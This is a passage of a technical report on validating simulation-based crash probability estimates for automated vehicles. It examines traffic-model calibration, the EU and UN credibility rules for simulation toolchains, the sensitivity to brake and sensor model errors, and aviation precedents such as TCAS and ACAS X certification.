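Liu and colleagues used their Driving Intelligence Test to estimate that the crash rate of Autoware.Universe is about 1,000 times the human rate. The test is one of the few for which simulated human crashes have been compared with real ones in a published study. Its simulated drivers crash because they sometimes ignore one of the six nearest neighbouring vehicles for a while. In the underlying crash research, 41% of errors were attributed to recognition, 33% to decisions, 11% to performance and 7% to sleep.

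Liu and colleagues adjusted how often each type of error occurs until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. If Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and Iᵢ the factor by which they scale that error's probability, the simulated frequency of crash type k is

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ.

An optimiser finds the factors that minimise the total gap between R̂ₖ and the real frequencies Rₖ. Each factor must stay between 0.5 and 2, because crashes are proportional to errors only for small changes. The group then reruns the simulation and repeats the adjustment until the results settle.

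In the calibrated simulation, drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan crash records. This agreement is weak evidence of the simulation's fidelity, because the calibration adjusts the simulation towards real crash frequencies, and a model that matches the frequency of each crash type also matches their total. Liu and colleagues regard the agreement as confirmation, but they do not name the source of the target frequencies or describe any crashes set aside for testing. If the targets came from the same Michigan database as the comparison, the agreement shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

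The match in where crashes happen is somewhat better evidence. The simulation reproduced the distribution of crashes across road layouts in Ann Arbor, and the calibration formula does not target that distribution. But crash types and road layouts are closely related, so the match is only partly independent evidence.

In addition, the agreement is within 3%, but nobody knows the right target that precisely. The Michigan rate appears to cover the whole state, including winter and night driving, whereas the ODD is city streets by day in dry weather. In March 2025, the group was using a benchmark of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶.

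More seriously, different traffic models can produce the same human crash rate. Suppose real drivers make 100 dangerous moves per million miles and the other driver fails to avoid a crash in 3% of cases, which gives 3 crashes per million miles. A model with 10 dangerous moves per million miles and a 30% failure rate gives the same result. An ADS that fails to avoid a crash in 10% of cases would crash 10 times per million miles on the road, but only once in the simulator. The model would match the human crash rate perfectly, but its estimate for the ADS would be ten times too low.

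To tell these models apart, engineers need data on dangerous moves that did not end in a crash. Roadside cameras could count these moves and also measure traffic density and speed. Liu and colleagues had no real density or speed data to compare with their simulation. Two other tests would need only crash records. Engineers could calibrate a model on crashes in one Michigan city and predict those in another, or calibrate it on crash types and predict impact speeds. Liu and colleagues say that simulating human behaviour realistically over longer periods is an open problem.

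### Models built from real crashes

Researchers can start from recorded crashes instead of adjusting error rates until crashes appear. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrashSim, which uses a small library of crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving. Given a recorded scene of ordinary traffic, a model that interprets images and text picks out an interaction that could become dangerous, guided by NHTSA statistics on how common each crash type is. CrashSim then retrieves a similar crash from the library and uses it to steer a diffusion model, which generates the movements of all the vehicles.

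CrashSim generates crashes that look more like real ones than those from two competing methods. In real crashes, drivers usually notice the danger and brake before impact, and CrashSim reproduces this. With the other methods, the attacking car mostly keeps accelerating into the vehicle under test. Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and found that differences between five driving planners were clearer on this set than in ordinary traffic scenes.

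CrashSim's mix of crash types was also the closest to the real mix, but the real mix was one of its inputs, so this match is as weak as evidence as the Michigan match. The comparison of braking and reaction times is more informative, provided the real crashes used for it were not also in the library.

The probability of a particular crash is p, the probability that any crash occurs, multiplied by the probability of that particular crash given that a crash occurs. CrashSim addresses only the second factor. It provides no crash rate per mile and no likelihood ratios, so its 4,000 generated crashes cannot show whether an ADS crashes once in a million miles or once in a billion. It could still help engineers check a traffic model. If the weighted crashes of simulated human drivers involve much less braking than real crashes, something in the traffic distribution P is wrong. CrashSim could also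 suggest starting points for a proposal distribution, although an ADS will have some crashes that human drivers do not.

Tests based on crash records can also be too narrow. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) reconstructs real crashes from reports and video to obtain speeds, distances and braking, then removes outliers beyond the upper and lower quartiles before setting the range of each parameter. That may be sensible for finding typical failures efficiently, but in a crash rate estimate it would discard the extreme values that often matter most.

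### Evidence for parameters under the EU rules

Annex III of the EU regulation requires manufacturers to support parameter assumptions with evidence, such as data collection campaigns, accident research and evaluations of realistic driving behaviour. For critical scenarios, parameters should cover reasonably foreseeable values and "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". The European Commission's 2026 amendment leaves these provisions unchanged.

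A manufacturer that only replays recorded cut-ins, or trims the extremes as in the crash-derived search, would not meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues' competency test is a borderline case, since it excludes cut-ins that would require harder braking than any human driver in the data achieved. Excluding them is defensible in a test of basic skills, but an estimate of the crash rate has to include them.

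However, the Commission wrote the provision for choosing test scenarios, where including a value is enough. A rare-event estimate also needs the probability of that value, which the provision does not address. An exponential tail and a Pareto tail both extend beyond the observed data, so both satisfy the provision, even if one gives several times the crash probability of the other. The provision also does not specify how many recordings are enough, whether engineers must test the fit on held-out data, or how to treat dependence.

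The credibility assessment in Part 4 of the annex goes further and requires manufacturers to document their data and calibration procedures, identify the most influential parameters by sensitivity analysis, and describe uncertain critical parameters with distributions or confidence intervals. They must then propagate all uncertainties through the simulation. The Commission also asks them to quantify the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches. An authority could use these provisions to request most of the checks described above, including the use of rival tails and the intervals of Huang and colleagues.

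The manufacturer must also add safety margins that depend on the resulting uncertainty. Suppose that tails with ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.1 both fit the recordings, as they might with a few hundred thousand cut-ins or fewer. In the X > 5 example, the heavier tail gives a crash probability 4.6 times as high. A manufacturer using the exponential tail (ξ = 0) would have to keep its estimate below about a fifth of the acceptance criterion, or collect enough recordings to rule out the heavier tail.

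## Validating the simulator's sensors, vehicles and software

A simulator can have the right traffic distribution and still give the wrong crash probability, because a crash and a near miss may be only a metre apart. Suppose an ADS comes round a bend at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and finds a stationary car in its lane. In the simulator, the ADS takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

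20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 35 metres.

The distance at which the stationary car comes into view varies from bend to bend. Let it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 85 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. The ADS crashes if the distance is below 35 metres, which is 5 standard deviations below the mean, so p is again 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

If the real brakes achieve only 7.6 m/s², 5% less than in the simulator, the real stopping distance is 36.3 metres. Every encounter between 35 and 36.3 metres is a near miss in the simulator but a crash on the road, and the real crash probability is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Errors in timing and sensing have similar effects.

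| Difference between the real vehicle and the simulated one | Extra stopping distance | Real crash probability compared with the simulated one |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes 5% weaker | 1.3 m | 2.0 times |
| Response 0.05 seconds later | 1.0 m | 1.7 times |
| Stationary car detected 2 metres later | 2.0 m | 2.8 times |
| All three | 4.3 m | 8.6 times |
| Stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 2 metres | None on average | 1.6 times |

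The last row matters because real stopping distances vary with the tyres, the load and the road surface. A simulator that always uses the correct average leaves out the longest stops, which cause a disproportionate share of crashes.

### Records, code and sensitivity

The EU regulation addresses such errors in Annex III, Part 4, which requires a credibility assessment of the toolchain, meaning the linked simulation tools and models. The assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence. The manufacturer documents the assessment in a "simulation handbook", and the authority can audit the documents or run physical tests. Guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues suggests methods for each step of the assessment, but manufacturers may use others.

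The manufacturer must first store every version of the toolchain that produced certification data, and be able to trace each result to its version and set-up. If engineers correct the brake model halfway through a test, the authority can then tell which runs used the old one. The manufacturer must also document its data and calibration, and explain why it trusts the skills of the teams that validate and use the toolchain. The European Commission does not let the authority substitute its own judgement of those skills for the manufacturer's.

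Next, the manufacturer checks the code for numerical and logical flaws, for instance by comparing its results with exact solutions. The manufacturer must also test a wide enough range of inputs to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. This is especially important for rare-event estimates, because a search for crashes will also find crashes caused only by simulator faults.

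A separate check covers errors in the calculation, such as those from dividing time into steps. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and moves the car at the speed it had at the start of each step. During braking, this overstates the stopping distance by 20 × 0.1/2 = 1 metre, which multiplies the estimated crash probability by 1.7. Using the speed at the end of each step understates the distance by a metre and makes the estimate about 40% too low. Engineers can detect either error by repeating the run with shorter steps, because the error shrinks in proportion to the step length.

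The Commission does not specify which results manufacturers should examine in the sensitivity analysis that follows. In the bend example, a 1% drop in braking deceleration lengthens the stopping distance by only 0.7% but raises the crash probability by 14%. An analysis of stopping distances could therefore make the brake model look accurate enough when it is not. For a rare-event estimate, the authority should ask for the sensitivity of p.

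### Comparison with physical tests

The manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement, the thresholds and the scenarios in which it compares the simulator with reality. It must justify why its tolerance is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The Commission sets no numerical thresholds. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to give meaningful ones for every kind of toolchain.

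Many of the measures they describe would give the simulator in the bend example a good score. The simplest is the difference between the real and simulated peak values, divided by the real value. For stopping distance this is 3.6%, so a tolerance of 5% would accept the simulator even though it underestimates the crash probability by a factor of 2.6.

Correlation is even less suitable. While the simulated and real cars each brake at a constant rate, both speeds fall in a straight line, so their correlation is 1 even though the real brakes are weaker. The formula in the guidance takes the absolute value of the correlation, so a simulated car that sped up whenever the real one slowed down could also score 1.

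The Sprague–Geers metric separates errors of size from errors of timing and shape:

d_M = √(Σ sim² / Σ real²) − 1

d_P = (1/π) arccos(Σ sim × real / √(Σ sim² × Σ real²)).

The total error is √(d_M² + d_P²). In the bend example, the simulator's crash probability is half the real one, yet the total error for the speeds from the moment the stationary car comes into view is only about 2%.

Statistical comparisons with repeated track tests can favour a manufacturer that tests very little, because the usual procedure accepts the simulator unless the data show a significant difference. If real stops vary with a standard deviation of 2 metres, five stops would reveal the 1.3-metre bias only about one time in five. It would be better to require an upper limit on the bias. About 60 stops would determine the average to within half a metre at 95% confidence, which would limit the resulting error in p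 to about 30%. Comparing averages would still not detect a simulator that leaves out the variation between stops. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Ciuffo and colleagues also list, compares whole distributions.

Engineers can compare individual models with reality or test the complete toolchain. Ciuffo and colleagues consider both necessary for the highest credibility. A test of the complete toolchain alone can miss errors that cancel each other. For example, if the simulated brakes are 5% too strong and the simulated response is 0.066 seconds too slow, the two errors cancel at 20 m/s and the test shows perfect agreement. At 30 m/s, the simulated stopping distance is a metre too short, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance travelled during the response time grows in proportion to speed.

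The guidance explains how to measure such discrepancies but does not report how large they are in practice. For the complete toolchain, it recommends first replaying a recorded drive in the simulator, with the car following its real path, and comparing the simulated sensor signals with the recorded ones. Engineers then compare the objects the software detects from each set of signals. Finally, the ADS drives the simulated car itself, so an early difference in detection can change the rest of the drive.

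### Sensors and computing delays

Ciuffo and colleagues sort lidar and radar models into three levels of fidelity. Low-fidelity models take the list of nearby objects directly from the simulator, perhaps leaving out those hidden from view, so the ADS never overlooks a visible pedestrian. Medium-fidelity models add missed detections, false alarms and the effects of weather. High-fidelity models calculate sensor signals from a rendered three-dimensional scene. The guidance calls for the most detailed models in tests where perception is critical, which would probably include most tests of crash probability.

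One way to validate a sensor model is to run the perception software on real and simulated signals and compare the boxes it draws around objects. The score is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. The average score is a poor measure of rare failures. If the real sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the simulated one misses none, the average barely changes, but those misses may account for most of the crashes.

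The guidance's example for lane-detecting cameras has a similar limitation. It divides conditions into nominal, average and worst acceptable. The worst acceptable conditions extend to about the 95th percentile, and the example sets no performance requirements beyond that. This may be reasonable for specifying a camera, but if crashes happen once in ten million encounters, most of them could easily occur in the remaining 5% of conditions.

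Computing delays are hard to reproduce when the driving software runs on ordinary computers. Hardware-in-the-loop tests avoid this by connecting the vehicle's own computers to the simulator. These tests generally run in real time, so a hundred million runs would be impractical, but importance sampling may reduce the number enough to make them feasible. At 30 seconds each, the 570 runs in the X > 5 example would take less than five hours. The Commission requires manufacturers to measure the variance of random models and to be able to repeat their runs exactly. Exact repetition is difficult on hardware with varying delays, even though those delays are part of what the test should capture.

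Vehicle-in-the-loop tests put a real car into simulated traffic. On a test track, engineers can test the real brakes and tyres but only a few of the real sensors, such as simple ultrasonic ones. On an indoor test bed, they can send artificial signals to the real sensors, but the road is simulated. Neither set-up removes all model error, so engineers would have to combine results from several set-ups.

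### Learned simulators

Some developers replace hand-built sensor models with neural networks trained on recorded drives. A learned sensor simulator generates images or lidar signals for a given scene. A world model also predicts how the scene will develop, including what other drivers do. Even very realistic output is weak evidence that these models are accurate close to a crash, where there are few recordings to train on.

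Such simulators would probably score poorly on the guidance's scale for modelling approaches. The scale gives its lowest level to fully empirical models, which fit data without representing the underlying physics, because they can extrapolate little or not at all beyond the range of the data. The highest level requires physical models throughout. The concern about extrapolation is justified for rare crashes, but the scale seems too harsh for ordinary driving, where a learned camera model could well match real images better than a physical one.

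World models also make errors harder to trace. If one predicts too few crashes, the cause could be unrealistic images, simulated drivers that yield too readily, or both. If the developer trained the ADS and the world model on the same recordings, a hazard missing from those recordings would be missing from both the ADS's training and the simulated test.

End-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, may not produce a list of detected objects for engineers to compare. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group examine whether these systems need specific requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan was concerned, among other things, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the causes of accidents are hard to find.

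### From uncertainty to a safety margin

The last step of the EU assessment is to turn the uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure into a safety margin. The Commission gives no formula for this. Suppose the manufacturer's standard errors in the bend example are 2% for braking deceleration, 0.02 seconds for response time and 0.5 metres for detection distance. These correspond to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 metres of stopping distance, or 0.8 metres combined. At 95% confidence, the real stopping distance is at most 1.3 metres longer than the simulated one, and p is at most about twice as high. The manufacturer would therefore have to keep its estimate of p below half the limit for this scenario.

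Structural uncertainty adds to this. If two brake models both fit the test data but differ by a metre in extreme stops, that difference alone could require a further factor of 1.7. The lane-keeping system failed in two simulators but passed in a third on the same road, which suggests that structural differences can be much larger.

The Commission also asks manufacturers to distinguish random variation, which they cannot reduce, from lack of knowledge, which they can. Grip varies randomly from one stop to the next, so the simulation should include that variation, while the margin should cover uncertainty about the average grip. If engineers draw the braking deceleration at random in each run and log it, they can handle both by reweighting the runs, as they would for a traffic parameter.

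A margin based on more common events may be too small for crashes. Suppose the ADS stops with less than 20 metres to spare in about one in 740 simulated encounters. If the real brakes are 5% weaker than the simulated ones, this would happen 1.5 times as often on the road, but a crash would be 2.0 times as likely. Multiplying the simulated crash probability by 1.5 would therefore underestimate the risk. It would be safer to apply the margin to the stopping distance and run the simulation again.

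### The UN rules and ISO/PAS 34506

The UN regulation R185, which is not yet in force, takes a similar approach. UN News reports that it requires manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley writes that the draft of the parallel global technical regulation requires toolchains to be credible and understood, so that authorities can rely on both the results and their stated limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal to amend that draft would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

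The accompanying guidance includes frameworks for simulation credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The guidance may help authorities ask similar questions, but it cannot set a numerical margin because it adds no obligations.

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published in November, is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It covers how the environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Manufacturers can use it to support an application under R185, but they must still meet the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a developer of automated driving software that contributed to the standard, hopes the standard will develop to include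 the latest advances in simulation.

The standard is narrower than the EU assessment in that, according to ISO, it does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. A test of the whole environment might still reveal the wrong braking deceleration in the bend example, but a certificate under the standard would not replace a check of the brake model itself.

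### Credibility levels and margins at the UN

The UN permits virtual testing instead of physical tests of emergency braking in cars, under a supplement listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024). In November 2025, France proposed a general guideline for virtual testing in approvals. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants preferred to start from the ADS regulation rather than the emergency braking rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

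GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels and safety margins were still unresolved after a later workshop, where participants suggested a small working group and written contributions. A separate group working on the second phase of the ADS rules holds its first session in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and must deliver draft proposals by January 2029. Until there is an agreement, authorities will probably have to negotiate margins case by case.

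Ciuffo and colleagues describe two existing scales that show what credibility levels could look like. NASA developed the first after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and it covers eight factors, including validation, input data and management. The second has six categories, each scored from 0 to 3, and summarises the scores by their minimum, mean and maximum. The minimum is the most useful for approval, because a toolchain with a 0 for validation and a 3 in every other category would have a mean of 2.5 even though nobody had properly compared it with reality.

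Both scales rate the quality of the evidence, not the size of the error. A toolchain could earn the top level through careful documentation and independent review despite a known error of a factor of two in p, while one with a poor record could happen to be accurate. An authority would therefore need a separate margin for each application, even if the UN agreed on credibility levels.

### Testing a crash probability

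The EU assessment mainly tests whether a simulator reproduces individual manoeuvres. Its rules on uncertainty could go further, since they apply to whatever result the manufacturer submits, and that result could be a crash probability. But neither the regulation nor the JRC guidance describes how to test one against reality. Such a test has to measure how often the simulator and the real vehicle disagree about the outcome:

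p_real = p_sim + P(safe in simulation, crash in reality) − P(crash in simulation, safe in reality).

Importance sampling makes part of this test affordable, because it produces many simulated cases close to the boundary. Suppose engineers select 30 runs in which the simulated ADS stopped with less than 2 metres to spare, choosing them in proportion to their real-world probability. They repeat each on a track with a soft dummy car. In the simulator, such near misses have a probability of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter. With brakes 5% weaker than simulated, about 16 of the 30 would end in a collision. The corrected estimate is

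2.87 × 10⁻⁷ + (16/30) × 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ = 5.6 × 10⁻⁷,

which is the real crash probability. The 30 track tests contribute a standard error of about 8%. Engineers would also have to repeat some of the simulated crashes, to find any that the real vehicle avoids.

An authority could choose the cases itself, since the Commission allows it to carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. It should select them from the manufacturer's log after the toolchain is final, so that engineers cannot calibrate the simulator on them. A crash involving several moving vehicles would be much harder to stage, and small differences in their timing could decide the outcome. Engineers would then need to repeat each such case several times and compare the share of collisions.

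This test works when the simulator is slightly wrong near the boundary. It would miss a crash in a run that the simulator shows as comfortably safe, for example because low sun blinds the real camera but not the simulated one. Repeating randomly chosen safe runs on a track is unlikely to uncover such a crash. By the 3/T rule, with tests in place of hours, 1,000 track tests without a collision would only show that fewer than 0.3% of these runs end in a crash. Engineers need to look for these failures directly, by testing the real sensors in low sun, heavy rain and other conditions that are hard to simulate.

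## Simulated accident probabilities in aviation approval

Aviation authorities have relied on simulated accident probabilities for decades. The main example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. In the last minute before a possible collision, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. During its certification in the 1980s and 1990s, several organisations tested it in millions of simulated encounters. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reports that this analysis ultimately led to certification and to the US requirement that larger airliners carry TCAS.

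### Encounter models from radar data

An encounter model, the aviation equivalent of a base distribution, gives the probability of different kinds of close approach between two aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues built theirs at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using nine months of recordings from more than 120 radars, which cover about 24 million flight hours. A filter similar to TCAS's alert logic found 411,867 encounters. The group left out formation flights, parallel landings and possible military exercises, in which pilots fly close together on purpose.

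The model describes each encounter with sixteen variables, including altitude, speed, the angle between the flight paths, and the horizontal and vertical distances at the closest point. It draws their values from a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for one variable can depend on others. For example, it first draws an altitude layer and then a class of airspace that is realistic for that layer. A second network updates the climb and turn rates every second. If the model drew these rates independently, it would produce too many aircraft that climb steeply and turn sharply at the same time.

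Kochenderfer and colleagues then checked two features that are not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed altitudes in 12.46% of recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft approach each other very slowly, which are harder for TCAS, made up 0.34% of the recordings and 0.56% of the simulations. The group considered this realistic, but the model produces these encounters about 1.6 times as often as they occur in the recordings, a difference of three standard errors.

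### From encounters to a risk ratio

The usual measure of danger is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The benefit of TCAS is expressed by

risk ratio = P(NMAC | encounter, with TCAS) / P(NMAC | encounter, without TCAS).

A risk ratio of 10% means that TCAS reduces the number of NMACs by 90%, after counting any that it causes. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used this measure in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* to advise the FAA on replacing version 7.0. They simulated 500,000 encounters from the US model with different combinations of equipment and pilot response.

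Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters in the model lead to an NMAC. Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling to draw the miss distances. They drew small distances so often that about 45% of their encounters would lead to an NMAC without TCAS, then corrected the results with likelihood ratios. The weighted sample and a million draws without importance sampling both gave an NMAC probability of 0.0030, compared with about 0.0026 in the observed encounters.

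With version 7.1 on both aircraft, the NMAC probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, which is not especially rare by the standards of road crashes. Two million runs without importance sampling would estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%. For Espindle and colleagues, the main benefit of importance sampling was that it exposed the TCAS logic to a much larger number of difficult encounters.

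The table compares the risk ratios with earlier ones from a European encounter model. The European study tested only one of the two changes in version 7.1.

| Situation | US model, 7.0 | US model, 7.1 | European model, 7.0 | European model, one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow TCAS | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| One pilot ignores TCAS | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

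The differences between versions are small, but they are easier to detect when both versions are run through the same encounters. When both pilots followed TCAS, version 7.1 prevented about 18 NMACs for each one it introduced. Espindle and colleagues also separated the NMACs that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused. In the same case, the first group contributed 1.28% to the risk ratio and the second 0.31%. An authority could ask for the same separation for an ADS, so that an overall improvement does not hide new kinds of crash.

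The encounter model affects the risk ratio much more than the TCAS version does. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the US and European results to vertical manoeuvres, which make it harder for TCAS to predict an aircraft's altitude. In the US model, 60% to 75% of aircraft fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. Against aircraft without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.81% if the other aircraft flew level and 16.10% if it did not. Even if 35% flew level, the average would be about 14%, so most of the gap to the 23.1% found with the European model probably has other causes.

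### Approval and flight evidence

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how such results lead to approval. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, discuss the simulated safety and alert rates with regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. Once they agree, they publish a minimum standard that includes the collision avoidance logic as code. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then issue technical orders based on the standard, and manufacturers show that their equipment complies. Because the simulated probability supports a common design, each manufacturer does not have to produce its own estimate.

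The newer ACAS X family went through this process too. TCAS follows hand-written rules, whereas ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each possible instruction in a table that engineers computed by optimisation. In *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compares ACAS Xa, the airliner version, with TCAS 7.1 for EASA's use. It collected over 12 million flight hours of radar data and based its safety model on 22,876 encounters.

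In every encounter simulated in the safety model, the two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. EUROCONTROL reasoned that when two aircraft come close enough, only chance keeps them from passing even closer. The simulations covered about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour, equivalent to roughly 30 billion flight hours, and took three months. The simulated flight time is 2,500 times the recorded flight time, but the extra hours add no information about how pilots fly.

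ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed its instructions, and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions. EUROCONTROL searched for situations in which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS, and found that TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet if both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged this difference small compared with the overall benefit and recommended accepting ACAS Xa. Its *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists both ACAS Xa and TCAS 7.1 among the systems mandated in Europe.

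The evidence also included flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters to validate the simulation tools and find faults. These flights kept the aircraft safely apart and were not meant to demonstrate the collision risk. In a later evaluation, pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its alerts and tracking software.

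The part of ACAS Xa that tracks other aircraft was tested much less extensively than the part that chooses a manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL notes that the tracker was validated on tens of thousands of flight hours, often from flight trials, and recommends monitoring it throughout its operational life. Careful validation had missed two recent tracking faults in TCAS equipment, which took more than a year to find and correct.

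Authorities have since used similar simulations for other equipment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) produced a safety analysis to support the FAA's risk assessment and technical order for detect-and-avoid systems, which help drones stay clear of other aircraft.

### Faults found by simulation and by monitoring

Simulation also revealed a serious fault in TCAS, but finding a fault early does not prevent accidents if the correction comes years later. If the other aircraft moves unexpectedly, TCAS may need to reverse its instruction from climb to descend. According to Espindle and colleagues, European modelling found in early 2000 that version 7.0 sometimes failed to do this in time. The fault probably contributed to a near collision over Japan in January 2001 and to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, which killed 71 people. Espindle and colleagues published their analysis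 of the corrected version in 2009.

Monitoring showed that when TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", some climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed down. The standard simulation assumed that pilots begin the correct manoeuvre after five seconds, so it could not have revealed this mistake. TCAS version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "level off". Boeing asked for the new version to be optional, but EASA refused, citing wrong responses in European airspace.

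Pilot behaviour strongly affects the risk ratio. In the US model, TCAS version 7.1 leaves six times as much risk when one pilot ignores its instructions as when both respond. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* notes that pilots often do not respond exactly as TCAS is designed for them to. With an ADS, no driver has to follow instructions, but a simulation still has to predict how surrounding drivers will respond.

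### Automatic landing

Automatic landing is closer to an ADS because the equipment controls the vehicle itself. The FAA's Advisory Circular 120-28D, published in 1999, set numerical targets for landing in very low visibility:

| Event | Maximum probability per landing |
|---|---|
| Touching down less than 200 feet beyond the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ |
| Touching down more than 2,700 feet beyond the start | 10⁻⁶ |
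| Outer landing gear more than 70 feet from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ |
| Exceeding the structural load limit | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dangerous bank angle | 10⁻⁷ |

Under the 3/T rule, an applicant would need three million landings without the event to demonstrate a probability of 10⁻⁶ per landing by flight testing alone. Applicants therefore simulate landings with varying wind, aircraft weight and guidance errors, and use flight tests to validate the simulation.

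An aircraft whose outer wheels are 5 metres from its centreline can touch down about 16 metres to either side of the runway centreline before the wheels pass the 70-foot limit. If its sideways errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard deviation of 3.3 metres just meets the target. A hundred test landings would estimate the standard deviation with an error of about 7%. If the true value is 7% higher than 3.3 metres, the probability of passing the limit is five times the target. Flight tests can therefore check typical landings well, but the probability of an extreme landing still depends on the model.

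EASA's specifications for all-weather operations (CS-AWO) also set a limit of 10⁻⁶ for landing too short or too far to the side, averaged over all conditions. A second limit of 10⁻⁵ applies when one variable, such as wind, stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary. A similar rule for an ADS could limit the crash rate in low sun or heavy rain to ten times the overall criterion. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could meet an average target with a vehicle that is very dangerous in rare conditions.

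The FAA circular also includes wind models that applicants may use, so the authority provides part of the base distribution. Wind is much easier to model than traffic because it does not react to the aircraft's manoeuvres.

### Where road traffic differs

The encounter models mostly describe two aircraft for less than a minute. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) found that encounters with several aircraft were rarer than those with two but more frequent than expected, and had to extend the model to test them. On a city street, an ADS may have to consider a cyclist, a parked van, a pedestrian and three cars at once. The aviation method therefore suits a two-vehicle cut-in on a motorway much better than a busy junction.

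Air traffic is also easier to record than road traffic. Most of the relevant aircraft carry transponders, follow published procedures and appear on radar throughout the flight. The observed NMAC probability of 0.0026 implies about 1,000 NMACs among the 393,077 encounters that Espindle and colleagues describe, so researchers could compare the simulated baseline directly with real events. No existing dataset allows a comparable test for a crash that happens once in ten million cut-ins.

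Air traffic changes enough to make a model outdated. Espindle and colleagues mention the growth of regional jets, denser traffic and smaller vertical separations since the previous US model. EUROCONTROL found new speed profiles and flight routes in Europe. Road traffic may change faster as automated vehicles become common, and a software update could change the behaviour of thousands of them overnight.

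The tested software also differs. The logic of TCAS and ACAS Xa is public, and every manufacturer implements the same version. It receives a short list of positions and speeds and chooses from a small set of instructions. An ADS has to interpret camera, radar or lidar signals, and each manufacturer's software is different, so an authority could not approve one simulated design and then check that every manufacturer had implemented it correctly.

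TCAS approval and ADS approval differ most in the question the authority has to answer. For TCAS, the authority compares the same encounters with and without an added safety system. The encounter rate cancels out of the risk ratio, which is useful because even similar studies disagree on that rate. Two Lincoln Laboratory reports based on the same nine months of radar data give 0.021 and 0.0163 encounters per flight hour because they count flight hours differently. An ADS replaces the driver, so the comparison also needs a reference driver.

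TCAS also had a large margin for error. A risk ratio of either 12% or 23% is a large improvement over no TCAS, so the disagreement between the US and European models did not affect the basic decision. A similar disagreement could change the decision for an ADS that appears only 20% safer than human drivers.

Absolute collision rates are even harder to estimate. Espindle and colleagues' figures give about 8 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour when both aircraft have version 7.1 and responsive pilots. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision, which puts the collision rate below 8 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. They put the actual rate for jet airliners at about one collision per 650 million flight hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The two rates cover different aircraft and do not contradict each other, but a bound 50 times the observed rate would be little use for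 testing an ADS against a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

### A common model of road traffic

Aviation still offers a useful precedent for sharing traffic models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed most of the encounter models for different aircraft described in its *em overview*. Katz and colleagues note that many of these models are public. An independent body could maintain a similar model for road traffic, with separate versions for motorways, city streets and other operational design domains. Manufacturers would combine it with validated models of their own sensors and vehicles.

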